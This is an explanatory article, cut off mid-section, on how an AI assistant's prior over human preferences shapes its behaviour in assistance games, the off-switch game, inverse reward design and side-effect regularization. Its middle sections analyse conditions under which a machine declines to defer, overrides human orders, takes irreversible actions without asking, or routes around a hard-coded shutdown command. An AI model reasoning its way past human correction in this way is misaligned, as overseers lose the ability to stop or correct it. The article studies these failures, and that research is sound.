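# Is there a principled prior over values for an AI uncertain about human preferences?

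## Why a machine that assists people needs a prior over their preferences

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution that a reasoner holds over a set of possibilities before seeing the evidence. A machine that works on someone's behalf needs a prior over what that person might want, since it usually has to act before it can find out. Researchers disagree about where this prior should come from. Some hold that symmetry or simplicity singles out a correct starting point, while others hold that every choice of prior is partly a judgement. The choice matters most early on, when the machine has little evidence about the person's preferences.

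*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studies a small case of the problem, a flight-recommendation task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) returns to the task and sets out its mathematics. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The traveller then reveals which of the three they like best. The traveller has a fixed weight for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A flight's worth to the traveller is the sum of its four features, each multiplied by its weight. The assistant knows all of this except the weights.

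In the first round the assistant has seen no choices, so it has only its prior to go on. Suppose it spreads probability evenly over the five possible weights for each feature. The average weight is then zero for every feature, so all three flights have the same expected value and the assistant can do no better than pick at random. To do better it needs a lopsided prior, such as one on which most travellers dislike high prices, and it can't derive one from the arithmetic of the task.

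### Utility, reward and the missing unit

The weighted sum in the flight task is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much a person values it. In tasks with many steps, researchers usually work with a reward function, which expresses utility step by step as numbers for states and actions. The machine adds up these numbers over time.

If a person can only rank outcomes, any utilities in the right order will represent the ranking. To learn how far apart the outcomes are, one has to ask about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4. Setting Amsterdam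 at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead puts Bangkok at 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences. In general, if u represents a person's preferences over gambles, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Preferences over gambles therefore determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

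This is harmless when only one scale is involved, but it causes trouble when someone compares two. Two people may rank the three holidays the same way and accept the same lotteries, even though the options range from torture to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their preferences don't reveal the difference. An assistant that is unsure about a single person has the same problem, because it has to average utilities across several hypotheses about that person, and each hypothesis has its own unit.

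### From behaviour to probabilities

To learn from what a person does, the machine needs a human model, an assumption that links preferences to behaviour. In the flight task the traveller always picks the best flight. Real people slip, and the usual model makes them noisily rational: they choose better options more often, and their mistakes are rarer the more they cost. As a formula, the probability that a person with utility function u chooses option c from a menu is

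P(c | u) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ on the menu. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always take the best option. For a menu of two, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing here, because it cancels between top and bottom. Doubling every utility does change the prediction, in exactly the way that doubling β would, so choices by themselves reveal only the product of the two.

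One justification for the formula comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which derives it for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average, using a maximum-entropy argument (assume nothing further about how they choose). The formula also requires that the odds between two options not depend on which other options are available, a condition that goes back to Luce's choice axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other accounts of noisy choice are also plausible. Marketing researchers, for example, often assume instead that people maximise a utility disturbed by random shocks.

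Once the human model is in place, Bayes' rule does the rest. The model supplies the likelihood, the probability of the observed choice under each hypothesis about the person. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior:

P(u | c) = P(c | u)·P(u) / Σ P(c | u′)·P(u′).

A reduced version of the flight task has two flights, a cheap one with a stop and an expensive direct one, and two hypotheses about the traveller. A thrifty traveller values the cheap flight 2 units above the direct one. A hurried traveller values the direct flight 1 unit above the cheap one. With β = 1, the thrifty traveller picks the cheap flight with probability 0.88 and the hurried one with probability 0.27. The assistant starts with even odds and sees the traveller pick the cheap flight.

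| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the cheap choice | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Hurried | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

If the same two flights come up again, the cheap one is ahead by 0.77 × 2 − 0.23 × 1, or about 1.3 units, so the assistant recommends it. If the assistant had instead started with a probability of only 0.10 that the traveller is thrifty, the same observation would raise it to 0.27. The direct flight would still be ahead by about 0.2 units, and the assistant would recommend the flight the traveller had just turned down. A second cheap choice would raise the probability to 0.54 and reverse the recommendation. If the prior were zero, no number of choices would change it.

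### The assistance game

The model that most of this literature works with comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It is now usually called an assistance game, and it has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T, the probabilities with which a state and a pair of actions lead to the next state;
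- Θ, the possible reward parameters, one of which (θ) encodes what the human wants;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function, which the two players share;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the initial distribution over the first state and the reward parameter;
- γ, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start of the game, the first state and θ are drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, the human and the robot each act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The robot must therefore maximise a quantity that only the human can see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Fern and colleagues with a similar earlier model, in which a machine helps someone whose goal is hidden. In that model the human is part of the environment, whereas in the assistance game the human is a player who has a reason to teach the robot.

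"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items, and this choice can teach the robot about θ. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Its best choice depends only on its mean estimate of θ: paperclips alone if the mean is above 5/9, staples alone if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. If the robot had to act first, the mean of its prior would determine its choice.

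Suppose θ is 0.52. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that starts from a uniform prior and assumes the human is ignoring it concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human had given up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

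Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the posterior contains everything the robot needs to remember about the past. The posterior is computed from the prior, the human model and the observed actions, which makes the prior one of the few places where a designer's assumptions enter. The definition doesn't specify how to choose the prior. It assumes that θ is drawn from P₀ and that the robot holds the same P₀, so the robot's prior is correct by construction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still follows this convention. In practice there is no such draw, so someone has to specify P₀.

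Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, built a general proposal for AI on the same idea. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, matches these principles to the game's shared reward, the parameter that only the human sees, and the robot's assumption that the human's actions serve that reward.

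Russell also explains why a machine should keep track of its uncertainty about preferences. If no further evidence could ever arrive, the machine could replace all its hypotheses with their average reward function and lose nothing. When evidence may still come, this averaging is no longer valid, because the machine can gain by waiting, watching or asking. This potential gain leads to the cautious behaviour that Russell hopes for, such as letting a human switch the machine off (the "off-switch game"). The guarantee that a robot playing an assistance game will do people no harm on balance holds only under assumptions about the prior's bias and its support, meaning the set of hypotheses to which it gives any probability.

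### What today's assistants do instead

Few assistants in use work this way. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant recipe as pretraining on large amounts of data, fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards those they prefer. The paper argues that this recipe does nothing to encourage uncertainty about a user's goals, since it rewards single responses that raters like and so discourages clarifying questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are recent examples. The short account of training in their *System Card* (2026) mentions post-training towards the values in a written constitution and crowd workers who help through "preference selection", but no probability distribution over what a particular user might want.

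Some smaller-scale assistants use an explicit prior. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰. Their prior is a collection of existing houses, from which each training episode draws its goal. In tests on houses outside the training set, a simulated human finished more of the house with the assistant's help than alone, and needed 158 building actions instead of about 200.

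A method for learning preferences can have a prior even when nobody writes one down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that Ziebart and colleagues' well-known method for inferring rewards from behaviour places a prior on reward functions indirectly, by assuming that all courses of action are equally likely at the outset. RLHF also makes hidden assumptions. It uses the noisily rational formula to fit a reward function to people's comparisons, and according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The comparisons also cover only a small part of what users will ask for. For other requests, the fitted reward function depends on the initial network and how it happens to generalise, which amounts to a prior that no one chose.

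Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for something like a prior inside trained models. On the flight task, Gemma 2, a small language model from 2024, agreed with the ideal Bayesian assistant at close to the chance rate of one in three before any special training. Fine-tuning on the travellers' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's own recommendations raised it to 84%. The researchers could read an approximation of the ideal assistant's probabilities from the middle layers of this last model. They could also insert a different prior by intervening there, which partly changed the recommendations. Larger current models may well do better without such training, but the experiment suggests that a network can carry usable probabilities over a user's preferences that nobody programmed in. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*,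 think language models that act for users will need this ability because they have to infer preferences gradually over many interactions.

### Where a prior could come from

Philosophers of probability have long argued over the general version of this question, which they call "the problem of the priors". The rules of probability do not determine the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of observing a hundred ravens, all of them black. Some consistent priors then make it more probable that the next raven will be black, and others make it less probable.

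Subjective Bayesians accept this. They permit any coherent prior, meaning at least one that obeys the rules of probability, so two people with the same evidence can hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias. Roughly, one should spread probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This controversial rule is called the principle of indifference.

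In a 2021 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the 2016 paper, what the right prior over preferences is. Hadfield-Menell answered that much of the analysis of assistance games lacked a more rigorous way of developing priors. He provisionally suggested fitting the prior to data when building a product for a large group of users, and considering as broad a set of utility functions as possible when studying worst cases.

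There are five competing views about which prior to use, if any. The first, which an objective Bayesian would favor, is that symmetry and maximum entropy determine the prior. The second is that simpler preferences deserve more probability. Shah reports that Russell suggests something close to this, a prior that begins with fairly simple hypotheses and expands when they explain the data badly. The third is that the prior should be estimated from data about people, as Hadfield-Menell would do for a product. The fourth is that the prior is a judgement people have to make and be accountable for. The fifth is that we should use no single prior and instead look for actions that work well under many.

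## How much the prior changes what the machine does

In the two-flight example, a poor prior led to one bad recommendation, and the traveller's next choice corrected it. Mistakes do more harm when the machine can act before anyone can object. Researchers have therefore studied what would make a machine check with a person first, and how far that depends on its prior.

### The off-switch game

The simplest model of this decision comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. It is a small assistance game in which a robot is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a prior over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

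- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either approve it (yielding U) or switch the robot off (yielding 0).

Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.

A rational human approves the action exactly when U is zero or more, so deferring yields U or zero, whichever is larger. Acting at once yields U and switching off yields zero, so neither can do better than deferring. Because this holds for every value of U, deferring is also at least as good on average, whatever the prior. It is strictly better than both if the prior gives some probability to positive values of U and some to negative ones.

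This proof makes almost no assumptions about the prior, which is much of its appeal. A designer who can't say what people want could still count on the robot to check with the human. The proof does assume that the human's decision depends on U. If the robot models the human as a random event, like lightning that might trip the switch, deferring can never beat the better of the other two options.

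The prior still determines how much the robot gains by deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Its prior over her utility is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot defers by asking her first, she approves with probability 0.6, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18. Neth then moves the range up to between −10 and 90, which makes booking at once worth 40 and deferring worth 40.5. If the range moved up by another 10, Alice would be certain to approve and the robot would gain nothing by asking.

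| Range of the uniform prior | Booking at once | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

All three priors are equally spread out and differ only in how much of the range lies below zero. The gain from asking is the probability that Alice would refuse multiplied by the average harm her refusal prevents, which is 0.4 × 20 in the first row and 0.1 × 5 in the second. In the last row, the assistant is sure she won't refuse, so it has no reason either to ask or to avoid asking.

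A Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior shows the effect of spread. Let its mean be μ and its standard deviation σ, and write φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With a rational human, deferring is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which is

E[max(U, 0)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ).

Without asking, the robot can get μ by acting or 0 by switching off. Subtracting the larger of these gives

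gain = σ·φ(μ/σ) − |μ|·Φ(−|μ|/σ).

With μ = 1, the gain from asking is about 0.004 when σ is 0.5, 0.083 when σ is 1 and 0.396 when σ is 2. If interrupting the human reduces utility by 0.1, the robot asks only when σ is 2 and otherwise acts on its own, although its best guess of the action's utility is 1 in all three cases. Evidence narrows the robot's distribution over U and so shrinks the gain, which means a robot that starts out asking may later stop.

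### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

People sometimes reject what would be good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the toddler a large red off switch. For less extreme cases they use the noisily rational model, in which the human approves the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·U)). (Their own β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so that a larger value means a less reliable human.)

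Let π(U) be the probability that the human approves, and π′(U) the rate at which it rises with U. For a Gaussian prior, a standard identity gives the average value of deferring as μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′]. Subtracting the value of the robot's best unaided choice gives the theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove:

gain = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is what these corrections would cost if they had nothing to do with U. The first term measures how closely the human's decision follows U, multiplied by the variance of the prior. The robot should defer only when the first term is larger. A confident prior has a small variance, so it takes a very reliable human to make deferring worthwhile.

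The width of the prior has a large effect even when noise is moderate. With μ = 1 and β = 1, the gain from asking is about −0.23 when σ is 0.5, −0.13 when σ is 1 and 0.21 when σ is 2. The robot therefore asks only under the widest of these priors, even though the calculation includes no penalty for asking.

A robot's prior can be too wide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in a version of the game with a population of customers, whose values of U follow a Gaussian distribution. Each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of U, and the designer decides how uncertain the robot remains afterwards. More uncertainty always strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, but the value it produces for customers peaks when its spread equals that of the correct posterior. A robot that is too uncertain can't tell which action is worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions it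 has to choose from. The designer in this model can work out the correct spread because market research has supplied the distribution of customers.

Neth shows that a little unreliability can undo the guarantee. Suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because she misspeaks, the assistant mishears her, or she is deceiving herself about what she wants. Whether the assistant still defers then depends on the prior. With the prior from −10 to 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. With the prior from −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking at once is worth 10, so the assistant keeps asking until ε reaches about 31%. With the prior from 0 to 100, any chance of a misleading answer stops it from asking.

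This matters because the off-switch game was attractive as a way around writing down a correct reward function, which nobody knows how to do. Neth argues that a correct prior over preferences is presumably just as hard to write down, so the game doesn't make the problem easier. One objection is that an assistant should sometimes overrule an unreliable human. Neth accepts this for an assistant with a sensible prior, but points out that the same reasoning looks very bad when the prior is strange. His example, from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A confident machine that thought human answers might be misleading could carry out the plan without asking.

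A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that maximises it and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Such a machine has no reason to avoid hearing the human's answer, but deferring would also commit it to doing what the human says. With ε at 2%, hearing Alice out does not lower the expected utility of Neth's assistant, but it would book the hotel whatever she answered. Neth also doubts that real machines will meet the theorem's conditions, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and a machine that only approximates it can have reason to turn down free information.

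Other changes to the game also weaken the result. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) give the machine information that the human lacks. In their example, an assistant writes code to delete files on a computer that is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the human knows the version, and only the assistant can see which version the code suits. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair's expected payoff is 1. If it runs old code straight away and asks only about new code, their expected payoff is 7/4. The human here is perfectly rational, so the failure to defer comes entirely from the assistant's private information. Always deferring is optimal again when the assistant has no relevant information that the human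 lacks.

Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with relaxing two further assumptions, that the game lasts a single round and that asking is no burden. In a game of many rounds, a robot whose first proposal fails may do better to stay on and propose something else than to switch off as instructed. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off" removes this particular incentive. The burden of asking has no such simple fix. A robot that sought approval for every small movement would be useless, and one that asks selectively has to rely on its prior to decide when.

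### When the machine's model is wrong

The machines discussed so far have at least the right description of the problem. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose description may be wrong. At each step a human orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries out the order or does something else. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. If the robot's prior and its model of the human are correct, acting on its posterior mean of the weights earns at least as much reward, on average, as obeying every order. The robot can earn more because it learns what the human wants and can avoid the human's mistakes. Complete obedience is the best policy only if the human never makes mistakes.

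Milli and colleagues then gave the simulated robot the wrong list of features. The robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the past orders most probable, without a prior over the weights. Its list of features still worked like a prior, because leaving out a feature rules out every reward function that depends on it, just as giving those functions zero probability would. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes earned less reward than a robot that always obeyed. When irrelevant features were added, it obeyed more often than it needed to but still earned more than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. The equivalent advice for a prior is to give some probability to too many kinds of preference rather than too few.

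They also find some advantages in ignoring the prior. The maximum-likelihood robot always follows the human's first order if some weights would make that order the best one and its estimates can be large enough. A robot that acts on its posterior average may override even the first order if its prior is lopsided enough. The maximum-likelihood robot is also unaffected by a wrong estimate of β, the human's reliability. Since the human's choices depend only on the product of β and the weights, a wrong β makes the estimated weights too large or too small without changing which action the robot ranks best. For a robot with a prior, the assumed β determines how much each order counts against that prior, so a wrong value can change what the robot does. These are reasons to be wary of a strong prior early on, but they don't show that having no prior is better, since the posterior average is the best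 guide if the model is right.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether its model, given only that order, would have chosen the same action. If agreement is poor, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this recovered some of the reward lost to missing features and lost no reward when no features were missing.

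Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programming error that makes the machine certain of something false. The human's reward depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the machine has the correct prior over it. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. With probability 0.1, however, a sign error in its code makes it compute the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. The reward in the other cases is at most 2, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human does. Adding an option to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to use it.

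A hard-coded shutdown command helps because the human can order the safe action first, then a shutdown if the machine disobeys. This brings the expected reward to 0.9. The protection fails again if the machine can find a route to its goal that avoids the states where the command works.

The error in this example is in the reward model, which translates θ into reward, not in the prior over θ. Carey says that a trivial modification would produce the same problem with an erroneous prior. A prior of zero on θ = 1 does have this effect, since no order could then make the machine reconsider. But if the reward model is correct and the machine assumes that one in 200 of the human's orders is wrong, it will override an order to take the safe action only if its prior probability for θ = 1 is below about 1 in 10,000. The sign error is worse than a low but non-zero prior because it makes the human's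 orders irrelevant, while evidence can still overcome such a prior.

Defenders of assistance games reply that these are modelling errors, and that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. A sign error would ruin a machine with a fixed reward function too. The usual remedies are to include many different models among the hypotheses and keep some probability on each. This is a fair answer to the charge that assistance games are unusually fragile, but it doesn't restore the original promise that uncertainty about preferences would itself make a machine accept correction. As Carey points out, a shutdown button exists for when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior and reward model. He would prefer a small, separately verified module that works even when the prior or reward model is wrong.

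Carey and Milli and colleagues change the model around the prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the task fixed and vary the prior itself. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block and the robot places the last. Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that treats the human as someone working alone reasons that a builder of the first shape would always do this, and that a builder of the second would do it half the time. If b is its prior probability for the first shape, its posterior is

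b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is below one half whenever b is below 1/3, and the robot then puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If the human had placed a block on top instead, that would have confirmed the robot's mistake, so the human has no move that leads to the right shape. Making the human more reliable doesn't help, because the move at the side fits both shapes.

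The outcome changes if the robot assumes that the human chooses moves partly to inform it. A human who wants the second shape can make that clear by building upwards, so the robot takes a block at the side as a sign of the first shape. With a perfectly rational human, the robot becomes certain of the first shape from any prior above zero. The lower the prior, the more rational the human has to be for this to work. In this example, whether the same prior is harmless or decisive depends on how the robot models the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated these results for idealised players, and real people may not signal so consistently.

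### Caution when there is no one to ask

A machine in an unfamiliar situation can't always consult someone, so it sometimes has to find the cautious course by itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that the machine should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definitive statement of it. Designers write reward functions with particular environments in mind, so a reward function is evidence only of what they wanted in those environments.

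As a formula, let w be the weights of the true reward function and w̃ the weights the designer wrote down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The designer is noisily rational, and tends to pick a w̃ that leads to good behaviour according to w:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃).

Multiplying this likelihood, properly normalised, by a prior P(w) gives the posterior over what the designer wanted.

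The test environment is a grid called Lavaland. The designer expects only dirt, grass and targets, and trains the robot on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then faces maps that are 5% lava. Every possible weight for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the designer's reward function gives no information about lava. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior, so the robot's behaviour when it meets lava depends on that prior. The equations don't specify this prior, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function.

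Uncertainty about the value of lava isn't enough to keep the robot away from it. If the prior is symmetric around zero, lava is worth zero on average, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross it whenever that is shorter. The robot in the experiments instead draws a sample of weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. Some of the sampled weights make lava terrible, so the robot goes around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sample.

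In the experiments, this planner entered lava less often than one that took the designer's reward function literally. It also coped when lava registered as a target on one of two sensors that had always agreed in training. The results were similar when the robot had no direct indicator for lava and had to work from 50-dimensional raw observations. Every method did worse when the designer's reward was defined on the output of a terrain classifier. The literal planner went wrong when the classifier labelled lava as a target. The cautious planner had a harder inference to make, because the behaviour it used to infer the designer's wishes was planned on the classifier's labels rather than the raw observations.

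Planning for the worst case also requires choosing a zero point for each sampled reward function. Suppose there are two actions and two hypotheses, and the first action is better by 1 under one hypothesis while the second is better by 1 under the other. If the second action counts as zero under both, the first has a worst case of −1 and the robot picks the second. If the first action counts as zero instead, the robot picks the first, even though the preferences are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results by setting the average features of the training behaviour to zero, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They also note a drawback of this kind of caution: a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. To address this, they suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask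 the designer. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also leaves the choice of prior open, assuming only that there is one and that the posterior can be approximated.

Another way for a machine to be cautious is to avoid changes that it can't undo. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as an assistance game in which the human reveals the true reward function after a delay. Until then the machine has only a distribution D over possible reward functions. If the human has a fixed probability p of revealing the true one at each step, the best policy in the meantime is the one that maximises

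R′(s) = (1 − p)·E[R(s)] + p·E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)·γ. Both averages are over reward functions drawn from D, and V*(s) is the most that a machine starting from state s could achieve once it knew the reward function. The distribution therefore enters in two ways, through the average reward of a state and through how well the machine could pursue its eventual goal from there. If D gives every state the same average reward, only the second matters, and the machine does best by keeping its options open.

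Suppose the shortest way to a destination pushes a crate into a corner for good. The owner will later say whether they want the crate free or in the corner, and having it where they want it is worth 1 to them. If the two are equally probable, pushing the crate has an expected value of 0.5 and going round it has a value of 1, so the detour is worthwhile if the extra distance subtracts less than 0.5. If D puts a probability of 0.95 on the corner, the detour gains only 0.05, and the machine takes the short way even if the extra distance would subtract only 0.1. The machine is therefore more careful when the distribution is even than when it is lopsided, although neither distribution contains any information about how the crate could be moved.

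Turner and colleagues used this criterion to evaluate an existing method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises a machine for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly drawn goals. They compared it with an agent that only maximised its given reward, in two small grid worlds where the true goal arrived at step 10 of 20. One had a crate of this kind, and the other had a person the agent could bump into. The table shows the difference in score between the cautious agent and the ordinary one under three choices of D.

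| Distribution used for grading | Crate | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reward functions drawn uniformly at random | ahead in 78% of draws, by 15.59 on average | ahead in 49% of draws, by 1.22 on average |
| Certainty that the side effect is bad | +472 | +495 |
| Certainty of the exact opposite reward function | −2 | −20 |

The cautious agent gains a lot if the side effect is bad and loses little if the true goal is the reverse. Under random goals its advantage is much smaller, and in the second grid world it is ahead in only about half of the draws, which Turner and colleagues can't explain. They acknowledge that D is hard to specify, but suggest that methods like this one produce behaviour that doesn't depend much on it, and leave a proof to future work. A machine that values its ability to pursue many goals may also resist a human who tries to correct it.

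## The view that symmetry and maximum entropy fix the prior

Turner and colleagues needed a distribution over reward functions to grade their agents, and they first tried a uniform one. The usual defence of a uniform distribution is that a reasoner with no more reason to expect one possibility than another should give both the same probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace based his account of probability on equally possible cases, meaning those about which we are equally undecided. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), named the rule the principle of indifference and restricted it to cases where our evidence about each possibility has the same form and no possibility can be split into others of the same kind.

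The argument rests on consistency. Suppose an assistant has to guess which of two flights a traveller prefers, and knows only that one is called A and the other B. If someone swaps the names, the assistant has the same information as before, so it should give the flight now called A the same probability it gave the old A. But that flight used to be called B, and raising its probability from, say, 0.3 to 0.7 would be reacting to a name. The two probabilities must therefore be equal.

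The physicist Edwin Jaynes did much to turn this idea into a method. Jaynes (1968) points out in *Prior Probabilities* that once the likelihoods, losses and data are settled, the choice among admissible decisions (those for which no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some) depends only on the prior. An arbitrary prior would therefore make the choice arbitrary. To avoid this, Jaynes required that people with the same information assign the same probabilities. A uniform prior over human preferences would then mean that the information supports no other distribution, not that the preferences are evenly spread.

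Symmetry alone rarely fixes a single prior. In the flight task, an assistant that doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad should find a weight of 1 as probable as −1, and 0.5 as probable as −0.5. Many distributions meet this condition, because it doesn't fix how probable a weight of zero is or how probable strong preferences are compared with weak ones.

### Maximum entropy

In 1957 Jaynes proposed a rule for choosing among the distributions that remain. It selects the one with the greatest entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

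H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and reaches its maximum when all are equally probable. On Jaynes's view, any distribution with less than the maximum entropy the evidence permits expresses information that the reasoner doesn't have.

If the assistant knows only the five possible weights, the rule gives each a probability of 1/5. Suppose a survey then shows that travellers' average weight on price is −0.5. The rule now makes the probability of each weight w proportional to exp(λw), with λ chosen to give the right average. From −1 up to 1, the probabilities are about 0.46, 0.26, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05. The assistant will now favour cheap flights entirely because of the survey, since a flight's expected value depends only on the average weights. The entropy rule determines the rest of the distribution, which affects how fast the assistant's beliefs change as it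 observes the traveller's choices.

The same method works for a continuous quantity. Let u be the utility of some outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the machine knows only that its mean is m. It has to maximise −∫ p(u) ln p(u) du while keeping the total probability at 1 and the mean at m. With a multiplier for each constraint, α and λ, setting the derivative with respect to p(u) to zero gives

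−ln p(u) − 1 + α + λu = 0.

The logarithm of p is therefore a straight line in u, and normalising gives

p(u) = λ·exp(λu) / (exp(λ) − 1), where λ solves m = 1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ.

If m is 0.5, λ is zero and the distribution is uniform. If m is 0.7, λ is about 2.67, and the probability that u exceeds 0.9 is 0.25, compared with 0.10 under the uniform distribution. For a quantity that can take any real value and has a known mean and variance, the rule gives a Gaussian, which is the prior used in the off-switch game.

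### The base measure

The continuous version hides an assumption. With five weights, an even spread means equal probability for each. A continuous quantity has no such list of cases, and a distribution that is flat in u isn't flat in u². The value of −∫ p ln p also changes with the description. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, sets out the standard repair, which measures entropy relative to a base measure μ:

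S = −∫ f(x) ln( f(x)/μ(x) ) dx.

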